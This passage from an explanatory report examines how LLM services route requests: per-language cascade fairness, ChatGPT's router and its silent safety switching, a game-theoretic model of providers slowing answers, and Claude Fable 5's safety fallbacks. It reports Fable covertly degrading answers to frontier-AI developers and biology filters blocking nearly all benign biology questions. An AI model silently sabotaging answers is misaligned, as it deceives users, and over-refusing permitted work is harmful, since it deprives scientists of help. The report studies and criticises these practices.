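An escalated question has to go through both models, so users also wait longer in languages with high escalation rates. With the Llama 3.2 pair, 95% of questions finished within 630 milliseconds when the stronger model answered everything, and within 795 milliseconds when the cascade escalated half. The difference is a fraction of a second on a test with one-letter answers, but a chat service that writes a full reply, rejects it and starts again would make people wait noticeably longer.

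### Are equal quotas worth having?

The best argument for equal quotas is that they require only the language of each message, not graded answers, and reduce overall accuracy by almost nothing. They also protect users from differences in confidence unrelated to need, such as those in Llama 3.2's treatment of Bangla and Urdu. Where confidence is no guide at all, as on the academic questions, a provider has no good reason to escalate Bangla more than Urdu, yet Qwen3's cascade did so by 11 points. Two customers who pay the same price for a service that advertises its strongest model can also reasonably expect the same chance of getting it, regardless of the answers the other receives.

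The case against equal quotas is that they mostly moved calls from languages with poor answers to the language with the best ones. The accuracy of the worst-served language fell in five of the nine combinations, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. It stayed the same in three and rose in one, by a single question out of 658. The drop for Llama 3.2 on reading came even though the original allocation was hard to justify. Bangla was the only language to lose calls, and the lowest accuracy of any language fell from 43.8% to 42.7%, almost certainly because Bangla dropped into last place.

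In these results, the case against equal quotas is stronger where the weaker model does much worse in some languages than in others. A provider who wants to help the worst-served users would do better to set a minimum escalation rate for the languages that the weaker model handles badly, and leave English to the confidence ranking. With Llama 3.2 on reading, a minimum of 50% would have raised the rates for Hindi (43%) and Urdu (48%) while taking fewer calls from Bangla than equal quotas did. Nobody has tested such a minimum on these data, and it is cruder than Charusaie and Samadi's rule, which weighs each request's expected gain by how well its group is already served. Hossen and colleagues recommend estimating the benefit of escalation directly, because confidence is an uneven proxy for it.

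The mix of languages in the test also affects the comparison. Each language supplied a quarter of the questions, unlike in most services. If nine requests in ten were in English, the Qwen3 cascade on reading would have to raise its cut-off to escalate half of all requests, and would then escalate nearly half of the English questions instead of 28%. The same cut-off would escalate well over 60% of the questions in the other languages, if their margins are spread out in the usual way. Equal quotas would therefore reduce escalation rates in those languages far more than they did in the test, while the gain for English would be very small because it would be spread over so many more requests.

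### How far the results carry

All the models have between 1 and 4 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the models behind commercial assistants. They had to pick an answer letter immediately, without reasoning, and Qwen3's reasoning mode was switched off. Models that work through an academic question first might be confidently wrong less often. Multiple choice gives an unusually clean measure of confidence, so cascades could well do worse on free text. Three of the four languages come from South Asia, and results for Swahili or Korean may differ.

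The topic test has only 204 questions per language, so one question is worth about half a percentage point, and some of the differences above amount to one or two answers. The statistical tests also don't correct for the number of comparisons, which makes the two significant differences between the policies weaker evidence, especially as they point in opposite directions.

A provider might also choose a budget other than the 50% used in the language results. On the test hardware, the Qwen3 cascade took 3.1% less time at that budget than the stronger model alone. The Llama 3.2 cascade took 0.9% less time and used slightly more energy. The weaker models weren't much smaller than the stronger ones, and for these two pairs the questions with small margins tended to be long. Escalating 25% of questions saved 27.5% to 58.2% of the time, depending on the pair. The objection to a 50% budget is weaker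 for commercial models with a wide price gap. If the stronger model costs 25 times as much as the weaker one, a cascade that escalates half of its requests costs 54% as much as using the stronger model alone.

### Fairness rules inside other routers

Equal quotas fix how often each language gets the stronger model. A router can also pursue fairness alongside other goals, as in work on reducing carbon emissions. *Context Is Not Free* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for 21 countries, in which electricity in India produced 705 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2024, compared with 35 in Switzerland. A carbon-aware router can send a request to a region with cleaner power or use a smaller model. If requests have to stay close to the user, it can cut emissions only by using a smaller model, so people who live where power is dirty, including many Hindi speakers,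 will tend to get worse answers.

Zhang and colleagues describe FairCarbon, a router by Tingting Li and colleagues that takes this into account. For each request, it chooses a model, a type of processor and a region, balancing carbon, answer quality and fairness between regions. Its fairness term evens out model capacity across groups of users. This extends allocation parity from two models to many, so it has the same weakness as equal quotas. In the cascade experiment, the stronger models had the same capacity for everyone and still scored 69.5% in English and 56.5% in Urdu.

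When Zhang and colleagues compared FairCarbon with their own router, they removed its fairness term because their conversation logs contained no group labels. Without the term, FairCarbon emitted 13.4% less carbon than a router that couldn't change region. The comparison doesn't estimate how much carbon the fairness term would add, and a company whose logs lack group labels would have to drop the term too.

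Their own router, CarbonRouter, has a safeguard that works without labels. A model may answer a request only if its predicted quality on that request is at least 85% of the best available model's. If the best model's predicted score is 0.80, a smaller model needs at least 0.68. In simulations with five models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, CarbonRouter emitted 54.3% less carbon than a policy that keeps each conversation on one model, processor and region for as long as it can, and average predicted quality fell by 2.1%. Because the rule limits routing harm on each request, it could protect groups that nobody has identified. But this protection depends on accurate predictions. If the predictor overrates the small model in Urdu, Urdu requests will pass the 85% test and still get poor answers. The rule also does not reduce model bias, since it compares models with one another in the same language.

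A third approach sets a minimum quality for each group's answers. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* shows why a minimum for the overall average isn't enough. Suppose a provider requires an average quality of 0.85 and 95% of its traffic is in English. If English answers score 0.90, the average is at least 0.855 regardless of the other 5%, so those users could get worthless answers while the provider meets its target. The paper proposes a separate minimum for each segment of the traffic, such as a language, region or type of use, and keeps the overall minimum where meeting the separate ones wouldn't guarantee it. Because these minimums constrain outcomes, a language in which the weaker model does well can meet its minimum with few or no escalations.

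A provider may be unable to meet an absolute accuracy floor. On the academic questions, the stronger models in the cascade experiment got only 19% to 27% right in Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, so using them for every question would still have missed a floor of 30%. A provider could instead limit how far accuracy in each language may fall below the stronger model's accuracy in that language. It can always meet such a limit by escalating more questions, but it needs graded answers from both models in every language to check that it has. By the averages in the table above, escalating only half of the questions would have broken a five-point limit in all four languages, with or without equal quotas.

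## ChatGPT's automatic model switching and the provider's incentives

The cascade experiments in the last section assume a given budget for the stronger model. In a commercial service, the provider sets that budget and can change it at any time. OpenAI added a router to ChatGPT in August 2025, then removed it from the free and cheapest plans four months later and from its other individual plans in September 2026. OpenAI's reasons and its users' complaints show how cost, speed and the fear of losing users influence a routing policy.

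### The router that came with GPT-5

Before GPT-5, people on paid plans chose from a long menu of models. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the menu a "very confusing mess." According to the *GPT-5 system card*, GPT-5 in ChatGPT combined a fast model that answered most questions, a slower reasoning model that worked through a problem before answering, and a router that chose between them. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, whether the answer needed tools, and any explicit request such as "think hard about this." OpenAI kept training the router on when users switched models, which answers people preferred, and measured correctness. Once someone reached a usage limit, a smaller "mini" version of each model took over.

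OpenAI argued that the router was needed because most people don't choose a model well. In *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), a page on its training site, OpenAI told users that they no longer needed to pick the "right" model for a task. Usage figures support the argument. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*, Altman said shortly after the launch that use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to Plus, the $20-a-month plan. The Plus figure is the better evidence, because subscribers could already choose reasoning models and most didn't.

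The figures are also evidence against the suspicion that the router was a way to quietly give people weaker models, at least on average. They don't show whether it sent the right questions to the reasoning model. The six commercial routers that Wang and colleagues tested a year later did little better than chance at telling harder questions from easier ones.

The launch still went badly. OpenAI retired several older models with it, including GPT-4o, until then the default for most users. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, identified their removal as the biggest complaint when OpenAI's team took questions on Reddit. Goldman reported that some people had treated the old models as therapists, friends or romantic partners, and that many users thought GPT-5 was a single model when it was several, some weaker and cheaper than others. Jiaxuan You, a computer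 scientist who studies routing, believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, which would explain contradictions within an answer, but he could not confirm it. OpenAI raised usage limits and said it had fixed buggy routing.

Only paying users could easily override the router. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, all logged-in users got the automatic system, but only paid plans had a menu for selecting GPT-5 or GPT-5 Thinking directly. Five days after the launch, OpenAI introduced a choice of Auto, Fast and Thinking and brought GPT-4o back for all paying users. Engadget's *You can pick ChatGPT's older AI models again* quotes Altman as saying that most people "will want Auto." Users who knew to ask the model to think hard could also influence the router's choice.

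People with a model menu can switch models more easily, so the corrections that OpenAI trained the router on probably came mostly from subscribers. If the router made a mistake that mainly affected free users, the training data would contain fewer signs of it than of a mistake that mainly affected subscribers. This is a plausible case of the early bias that Moslem and Kelleher warn about in routers that keep learning from feedback.

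### Emotional messages go to a stricter model

In September 2025 OpenAI began to override subscribers' choices too. When a message touched on certain subjects, ChatGPT sent it to a stricter model, regardless of which model the user had selected. OpenAI had first described this as a safeguard for moments of "acute distress." Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, later said it applied to "sensitive or emotional topics," according to the AI news site The Decoder. Each switch lasted for one message. ChatGPT did not notify users of the switch and identified the substitute model only if they asked which model was answering.

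One user's technical tests suggested that ChatGPT often sent harmless emotional or personal messages, as well as questions about the chatbot's own persona or awareness, to a variant labeled "gpt-5-chat-safety." Users also found what seemed to be a second substitute, for messages that might be asking for something illegal.

Subscribers could not turn the switching off. *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers who accuse it of secretly switching* (Nield) quotes one who called the menu of models "basically UI theater." Subscribers arguably lost more than free users did, because they had paid for a choice of model that ChatGPT then overrode.

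OpenAI had a serious reason to switch models automatically. In the spring of 2025 it withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o so flattering that it sometimes affirmed destructive emotions, including suicidal ones. The people most attached to GPT-4o may have been those most at risk from it, and they were also the most likely to resent a substitute. Missing a message from somebody in danger is worse than a false alarm, because it can end in a death, while a false alarm usually produces a stiffer reply.

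That argument justifies switching models on weak evidence, but it doesn't justify switching without telling the user. A notice might upset someone in crisis, who could read it as rejection. Protecting the user is a much weaker reason for silence when the message was a question about the chatbot's personality.

The stricter model wasn't necessarily weaker. On October 3, OpenAI explained that it had been sending messages showing acute distress to its reasoning models, which are slower and more expensive to run. It had now trained its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, to handle them, and said that Instant did so as well as the reasoning model. From then on, distressed messages went to Instant if the user had selected Auto or a model without reasoning, so someone who had chosen GPT-4o still got a substitute. OpenAI's claim about Instant depends on its own judgment of what a good reply to such a message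 looks like.

### The rollback of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, when it released GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed automatic switching from the Free plan and from Go, a subscription that costs about $5 a month. People on these plans then got the fast model, GPT-5.2 Instant, unless they selected Thinking from a menu of tools. Subscribers to Plus and Pro, the more expensive individual plans, kept automatic switching.

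In the release notes, OpenAI said the change was meant "to maximize choice," which is hard to accept as it stands. It wrote that these users could "still" select Thinking, so they already had that option. The company changed only what happened to people who didn't choose, and four months earlier it had argued for the router on the grounds that most people don't choose well.

The Decoder relayed two other explanations from the magazine WIRED. OpenAI said that Free and Go users preferred the standard chat, and that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved. An unnamed source said that the router had reduced ChatGPT's daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. The Decoder added that sending more questions to expensive models cost OpenAI money, and Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*, presents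 saving money as the only motive. These explanations are compatible, since slow answers from expensive models can both raise the provider's costs and drive users away.

Altman's figures give a rough idea of how much access to reasoning models free users lost. If these users went back to selecting reasoning models as rarely as they did before GPT-5, their use of the models fell from 7% to under 1%, a drop of more than six sevenths. The figures don't show how many answers got worse.

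The rollback also stopped ChatGPT from switching these users' distressed messages to another model. OpenAI said that GPT-5.2 Instant now scored better on safety benchmarks. That may well be true, but the protection that had justified overriding people's choices in September lasted about three months for most of them.

### Menus and thinking time in 2026

Subscribers kept automatic switching for another nine months, though it became less prominent. In March 2026 OpenAI simplified the menu for paid plans to Instant, Thinking and, on some plans, Pro. Auto became a setting behind a "Configure" button and stayed on for people whose last chat had used it. In June OpenAI changed the menu again, to levels such as Instant, Medium and High, and moved automatic switching into ChatGPT's general settings.

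During this period, subscribers could turn off automatic switching but couldn't always see when it happened. According to OpenAI's June 2026 help page *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, users who selected Thinking always saw a trace of the model's reasoning, but when Instant switched to Thinking automatically, ChatGPT might show no trace if the reasoning was brief.

A provider can also spend less on an answer without changing the model. In September 2025 OpenAI let subscribers set how long GPT-5 would think, and the new default, Standard, was lower than the previous default for Plus. On January 10, 2026, it reduced the thinking time for Standard and Light because it had observed that users preferred faster responses. It also reduced Extended, a longer setting, by mistake. It cut Standard again on February 3, then restored Extended the next day and listed all the changes in its release notes. For 25 days,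 people who chose Extended got less thinking time under the same label, and a record of which model answered each request would not have shown the change.

On September 14, 2026, OpenAI retired automatic switching from Instant to Thinking for Plus and Pro subscribers as well. The entry gives no reason, but it specifies that ChatGPT can still switch models for safety purposes, so the type of switching that users had objected to most remained.

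### How ChatGPT chooses now

The choice of model now depends mostly on the user's plan and otherwise on the user's own selection. The table follows OpenAI's help page as of late October 2026.

| Plan | Everyday chat | When the user asks for more thinking | Automatic switch to more thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | Luna | "Think," which also uses Luna | Ended December 2025 |
| Plus | GPT-6 Sol | The same model at Medium or High | Ended September 2026 |
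| Pro | GPT-6 Sol | Up to Extra High, or GPT-6 Pro, which runs on the stronger Astra model | Ended September 2026 |
| Business | GPT-6 Sol | As for Pro | Available as a setting |

OpenAI's pages conflict on which Luna model free users get. The help page lists GPT-5.6 Luna, while the October 7 release note lists GPT-6 Luna.

ChatGPT still switches people between models when they reach usage limits. Someone who runs out of thinking allowance may continue on another model. When subscribers to the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance for GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at Medium. Workplace administrators may control which models staff can use. OpenAI also applies extra checks to some biology and cybersecurity requests, which the next section covers.

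The difference between free and paying ChatGPT users is now of another kind. In May 2026 everyone had the same default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, and ChatGPT switched anyone who reached the limit to a mini version that wasn't listed in any menu. In August OpenAI made Luna, the cheapest GPT-5.6 model, the default on the Free and Go plans, and soon afterward it removed the limit on text chats for those plans, subject to safeguards against abuse. Free users can now send any number of text messages but can't use Sol in ChatGPT.

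Anyone can read which plan gets which family of models, but the labels users select are less clear. In March 2026, selecting "Thinking" gave free users GPT-5.4 mini and subscribers the full GPT-5.4 model.

Subscribers now have another reason to avoid the stronger settings. *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that from December, Plus, Pro and Business users would have one allowance for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI will measure it in tokens, so advanced models and complex tasks will use it up faster. Instant chat is exempt. A subscriber who selects High for a difficult question will therefore have less left for programming. When the router chose automatically, most people never had to think about usage.

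### A game between provider and user

OpenAI said it made the December rollback because users preferred fast answers, while its critics said the company wanted cheaper ones. *Routing, Cascades, and User Choice for LLMs* (Mahmood, 2026) works out when those preferences lead to the same routing policy. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it.

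The provider has a standard model and a reasoning model, and it decides which one answers first. If it starts with the standard model, it also sets the probability of escalating the task to the reasoning model after a failed answer. The user sees this policy and decides how likely they are to give up after a failure instead of trying again.

Each attempt costs the provider *c* in computing, delays the user by *t*, and succeeds with probability *p*. The reasoning model is slower, more expensive and more often right. A solved task is worth *V* to the user. If the user gives up, the provider loses *P* in expected revenue, because some users who give up on a task also cancel their subscriptions. Mahmood expresses *c*, *t*, *V* and *P* in the same units of money.

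Another attempt is worth *V* × *p* − *t* to the user. If that is positive, the user keeps trying until the task is solved, which takes 1/*p* attempts on average. The provider then spends *c*/*p* in total and the user is left with *V* − *t*/*p*. The example below uses *V* = 1.

| | Standard model | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success per attempt | 10% | 80% |
| Delay per attempt | 0.05 | 0.30 |
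| Computing cost per attempt | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| Value to the user of one more attempt | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Average number of attempts | 10 | 1.25 |
| Provider's total cost | 0.30 | 0.625 |
| User's net benefit | 0.50 | 0.625 |

The number 0.625 appears twice by coincidence. Trying again is worthwhile for the user with either model, so the user stays whichever one the provider picks. The provider therefore never incurs the penalty for losing the user, and it picks the standard model because 0.30 is less than 0.625. The user would have been better off by 0.125 with the reasoning model.

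A cascade that passed every failure to the reasoning model would give the user 0.6125, nearly as much as starting with the reasoning model. But it would cost the provider 0.5925, and Mahmood proves that the cheapest policy never includes escalation when both models are worth the user's wait. In that case, the provider and the user prefer the same model only if the one that costs less per solved task also takes less time per solved task. For that to happen in the example, the reasoning model would have to cost less than 0.24 per attempt instead of 0.50.

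In this example, the provider's choice saves it more per task (0.325) than the user loses (0.125), so a cheaper subscription could leave both better off. OpenAI's free plan is arguably a trade of this kind. The objection is stronger when the user pays a fixed price and the provider keeps the whole saving, or when the user doesn't know which model they are getting.

The user does much worse if only the reasoning model is worth the wait. Suppose that waiting for each attempt by the standard model lowers the user's payoff by 0.15 instead of 0.05, which is more than the 0.10 that the attempt is worth. The user will now give up after the first failure unless each failure brings at least a 7.4% chance of escalation. If losing the user would cost the provider more than about 0.44, its cheapest policy is to escalate with exactly that probability after each failure. The user then stays and gets an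 average payoff of −0.05, the same as if they had quit after the first failure. Going straight to the reasoning model would have given them 0.625.

The December rollback could be the opposite case, in which only the standard model is worth the wait. People with a quick question might leave if ChatGPT took minutes to answer, and then removing the router would suit both them and OpenAI. The reported fall in daily users fits that explanation, but it would also fit a mixture in which most people wanted speed and a minority with hard questions lost answers they would have waited for. One default for everyone on a plan can't suit both groups. The Think button is meant for that minority, but the old usage figures suggest few people would select it.

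### Slowing a model so that users give up

Mahmood's most unsettling result is that the provider can gain by making its models slower. Suppose that losing the user in the main example costs the provider only 0.20. If the provider raises the standard model's delay from 0.05 to 0.11, another attempt is no longer worth the wait, so the user gives up if the first attempt fails, which happens nine times in ten. The provider's average cost falls from 0.30 to 0.21, which consists of 0.03 for the one attempt and 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.18 for losing the user. The user's net benefit falls from 0.50 to −0.01.

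Slowing the models is profitable for the provider as long as *P* is below the lower of the two costs per solved task, which is 0.30 here. Above that, losing users costs more than serving them. Mahmood describes the delay as a hidden price increase that a provider can use when competition prevents it from raising its subscription price.

OpenAI's release notes contain no sign of this. The cuts to thinking time in early 2026 made answers faster, but they also reduced the computing used for each answer. If they also made answers less likely to be right, subscribers waited less but got lower quality.

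Mahmood suggests that users could be protected by their readiness to cancel, a guarantee from the provider, or the freedom to opt out of routing by selecting a model. ChatGPT's subscribers have had some freedom to select a model since the week of the launch, except when a message triggers the safety switching. Users on the Free and Go plans can now choose only whether Luna thinks for longer.

### What the game leaves out

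Mahmood assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. This matters a lot in the example, where the user succeeds by asking the standard model ten times. Real models often fail because they can't do the task, and then asking again doesn't help much. At the other extreme, suppose that each model either solves a task the first time or never does. A user who knows this leaves after one failure. The user's net benefit is then 0.05 with the standard model and 0.50 with the reasoning model, a far bigger difference than before. The provider still prefers the standard model unless losing the user would cost it more than about 0.67. Most tasks probably fall between these extremes, because people reword their requests and add detail.

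The user in Mahmood's game also knows the success rates and the chance of escalation, and sticks to one rule for giving up. ChatGPT's users don't know those numbers, and would find them difficult to learn from experience because OpenAI has changed its menus, models and limits several times in a year. Mahmood suggests that users could act on estimates instead, but someone who doesn't know that a stronger model exists won't leave to look for it.

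Other assumptions are easier to relax. Mahmood considers one provider, one user and two models, but expects the analysis to extend to more models. Mahmood also assumes that the user loses only time by making another attempt. This fits unlimited text chat on the Free plan, but fits paid plans less well once thinking draws down a shared allowance. Mahmood didn't estimate any of the quantities from a real service, so the results are purely theoretical.

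### Which users would fare worst

Mahmood doesn't divide users into groups, but the penalty *P* must differ between groups. It should be low for people who are unlikely to leave, such as those who write in a language that competing services handle badly, and for people whose departure would cost the provider little revenue. It's reasonable to infer from the game that a provider gains most by giving slower or weaker service to the groups with the fewest alternatives, but nobody has shown that OpenAI or any other provider does this.

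Free users pay no subscription, which lowers *P*, but they may upgrade later, and losing them hurts a company that tracks its daily users. OpenAI also began testing advertisements on the Free and Go plans in February 2026, so it now loses some advertising revenue each time one of these users leaves. However, advertising revenue depends on attention, which gives OpenAI an incentive to keep people in the conversation whether or not ChatGPT solves their tasks.

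Rules based on plans can also affect language groups unequally. OpenAI launched Go in India in August 2025 at 399 rupees a month, and from November offered people there a free year of it. If Hindi and Bangla speakers are more often on Free or Go than English speakers, they will reach the stronger model less often, even though the rule isn't based on language. In one of the cascades that Hossen and colleagues tested, the stronger model helped more in Bangla, Hindi and Urdu than in English, so Hindi and Bangla speakers could also lose more from having less access to it. OpenAI's release notes contain no figures on plans by language.

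A group can lose more even when the provider applies one rule to everybody and *P* plays no part. Suppose that in one group's language the standard model in the main example succeeds 6% of the time instead of 10%, while the reasoning model still succeeds 80% of the time. The standard model's cost per solved task rises to 0.50, still below 0.625, so the provider keeps using it. This group's users need almost 17 attempts on average and end up with 0.17 instead of 0.50. The routing harm is 0.46 for them and 0.125 for everyone else. They don't leave, because another attempt is still barely worth making, so the provider's count of lost users would show no difference between the groups.

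## Safety filters that pass requests to a weaker model: Claude Fable 5 and Codex

Companies sometimes hand requests to a weaker model for safety as well as to save money. By 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had models so capable in hacking or biology that the companies feared they could help someone do serious damage. Both began sending requests that looked dangerous to weaker models. The rule is the same for everyone, but it is hardest on people whose ordinary work resembles preparation for an attack, such as security testers and virologists.

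### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which at first went only to vetted security partners, and differs only in its safeguards. Classifiers check each request to Fable for signs of cyberattacks, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using Claude's answers to train a competing model. When a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, then the company's next most capable model, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic defended the design by arguing that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal.

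In Anthropic's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. This is an average over all users, so a small group could still have met fallbacks constantly. Suppose that 4% of users work in biology or security and trigger a fallback in every session, while the other 96% trigger one in 1% of their sessions. The average is 0.04 × 100 + 0.96 × 1, or just under 5%. Something like this probably happened. Vals AI, a model-testing company, reported that Fable refused nearly every biology and cybersecurity question, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

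### A biology filter made broad on purpose

Anthropic had long blocked a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. For Fable, it sent most requests about biology and chemistry to Opus. Anthropic said it did this because well-resourced groups might use Fable for dangerous research and because the model had become much better at real scientific tasks. In one test, Mythos 5 predicted how genetic changes to a virus used in gene therapy would affect the assembly of its shell. It did better than specialized protein models, although Anthropic hadn't trained it for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

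Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model's safety document, describes a more worrying result. Six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered version of a fungus that attacks rice. Two of the three teams with general microbiologists beat all three teams with plant disease specialists, so the model seemed to make up for the missing expertise. Six teams are too few to prove that, but Anthropic treated the exercise as its strongest sign that the model could help with new kinds of biological weapons.

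Anthropic could have delayed Fable until it had a more precise filter, which it estimated would have taken weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says Anthropic instead launched with "almost all biology queries blocked" because misuse could be catastrophic, and expected many harmless questions to go to the weaker model, Opus. People with biology questions were no worse off than under a delay, since they would have used Opus either way, but they were at a disadvantage compared with programmers and financial analysts, who got the new model at once.

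Students with textbook questions probably lost little by getting Opus's answer instead of Fable's. Vals AI ran GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with Opus answering whatever Fable refused, and together they got 93.18% right, the second-best score of any model. When Vals counted every refusal as a failure, the score fell to 55.56%, so Opus had correctly answered about 38% of the test in Fable's place. Clinicians may have lost more, because Fable's lead over other Claude models grows with the length and complexity of the task.

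Professional biologists lost the most from this routing. In blinded comparisons, Anthropic's scientists preferred Mythos's molecular biology hypotheses to those of Opus-class models about 80% of the time. The company's protein designers used Mythos 5 to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it has an interest in making the model look impressive. But Fable is the same model as Mythos, so they are the best available estimate of how much routing a request to Opus harms a biologist. Anthropic's researchers kept using Mythos for this work. The company's *Claude accelerates protein design* reports results they got partly with Mythos and acknowledges that such tasks were "currently blocked in our most capable model."

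On August 6 Anthropic replaced the biology classifier. It had rewritten the rules for what to flag, with more detailed exceptions for harmless uses, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new data that followed the rules. In the company's tests, this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Anthropic expected most of the improvement in everyday questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework, and said clinicians would get more help too. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to an Opus model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

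Most of the remaining fallbacks don't count as mistakes, because Anthropic defines a false positive as a flag on content outside the classifier's scope, and that scope includes dual-use research, which could serve good or harmful ends. A virologist developing a vaccine could be sent to the weaker model on every request without raising the false-positive rate. Since most biology questions presumably come from people who aren't biologists, an 85% cut in fallbacks could also leave biologists with almost as many as before.

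In September Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* repeats the 85% figure for medical and biology questions and adds that some users could see about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, who founded a routing company, told Axios that his customers wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Because these customers could leave, Anthropic had a commercial reason to narrow the filters as well as a scientific one.

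### Limits that users could not see

One safeguard at launch worked differently. If a user asked Fable for help building frontier AI models, for instance with the systems that train them across many machines, Fable would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make the answer worse without telling the user.

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the original system card on how the covert limits would work. Anthropic could change the prompt, add "steering vectors" that push the model's internal activity in a chosen direction, or apply a small set of retrained parameters. It estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) gives the same share of traffic. The revised system card no longer includes the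 estimate in its description of these safeguards. The 0.03% figure can't be compared directly with the 5% for visible fallbacks, which is a share of sessions rather than traffic.

Anthropic's reason was that Fable could speed up developers building equally dangerous systems without equal safeguards. Anthropic's terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models. But Anthropic competes with the developers it was slowing down. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research. Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies" to slow down research that might conflict with the company's goals.

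Much of the anger was about the secrecy. The Interconnects blog post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the visible biology and cybersecurity filters frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and mainly criticized the hidden limits. Goldman reported that some AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic had joined the critics.

Within a day or so of the launch, Anthropic apologized and promised to make the safeguard visible. From that week, flagged requests about frontier AI development went to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as biology requests did. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's explanation for hiding the safeguard at first. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, whereas the company could aim a hidden one more narrowly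 and launch sooner "with very few false positives."

So openness had a drawback, and Anthropic warned that users might get more false positives while it refined the new classifier. It was still better for the people flagged, because a notice lets them take the question to another model. Without one, someone given a deliberately weakened training program may spend days looking for the fault in their own work. As with ChatGPT's cuts to thinking time, users could not detect the limit from a record of which model answered.

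### What happens to a flagged request now

Fallbacks have since spread to models below Fable. The table combines the rules from Anthropic's help page for Fable and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*.

| Type of request | Sent to a Fable model | Sent to Opus 5.5 | Sent to Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers | Opus 4.8 answers |
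| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Frontier AI development | Opus 5 answers | Opus 5 answers | No fallback |
| Extracting the model's private reasoning | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |

In the Claude apps, a notice explains each switch, and a label on the answer identifies the model that wrote it. ChatGPT gave neither when it switched models on sensitive topics. Claude users can turn off automatic switching in the settings, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose a weaker model. Customers who connect Claude to their own software through the API receive only a code showing that Fable stopped, unless they set up a fallback.

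A flag can affect later answers too, because the conversation stays on Opus until the user changes back. The same classifier may fire again if the original request is still in the conversation. Anthropic also runs the checks on everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory of earlier chats. A hospital administrator who uploads a toxicology report to have its formatting fixed could therefore be switched to the weaker model because of text someone else wrote.

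Wrongly flagged users may also have to pay. If a classifier blocks a request under the biology, distillation or frontier AI development categories before the model has written anything, Anthropic still charges for it, to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. If Opus then answers, Anthropic charges for that separately at Opus's rates, with a credit that covers part of the extra cost. Fable 5's launch price was $10 per million input tokens, so a blocked request with 100,000 tokens of laboratory notes would cost about $1, not including the charge for Opus's answer.

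Anthropic says that these three categories had its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, so its rate for cybersecurity must be higher. It hasn't published the rates themselves. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests that it blocks at this stage.

### Testers who could not easily tell which model answered

The notices appear in the conversation, which is of little use to someone running thousands of test questions automatically. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded each switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer, so evaluators who used it had to search the logs to tell Fable 5's answers from Opus 4.8's.

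Artificial Analysis, which tested Fable before the launch, found fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its index and published a blended score. Vals AI published two sets of scores, one with Opus's answers and one that treated refusals as failures. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, about 35% of tasks triggered the safeguards. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over. Those are different tasks, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of switching models. ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic would have kept the secret test questions for 30 days.

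A blended score can misrepresent the service that almost every user receives. A web developer gets answers almost entirely from Fable and a virologist almost entirely from Opus, while the published score falls somewhere between the two models' scores. The score can also go out of date without any change to the models, because Anthropic can adjust its classifiers at any time.

### OpenAI's rerouting in Codex

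OpenAI set up a fallback four months before Anthropic did. GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for OpenAI's coding agent, was the first that the company treated as having High cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for managing dangerous abilities. From February 2026, OpenAI used classifiers to detect suspicious activity and rerouted high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which was less capable at hacking.

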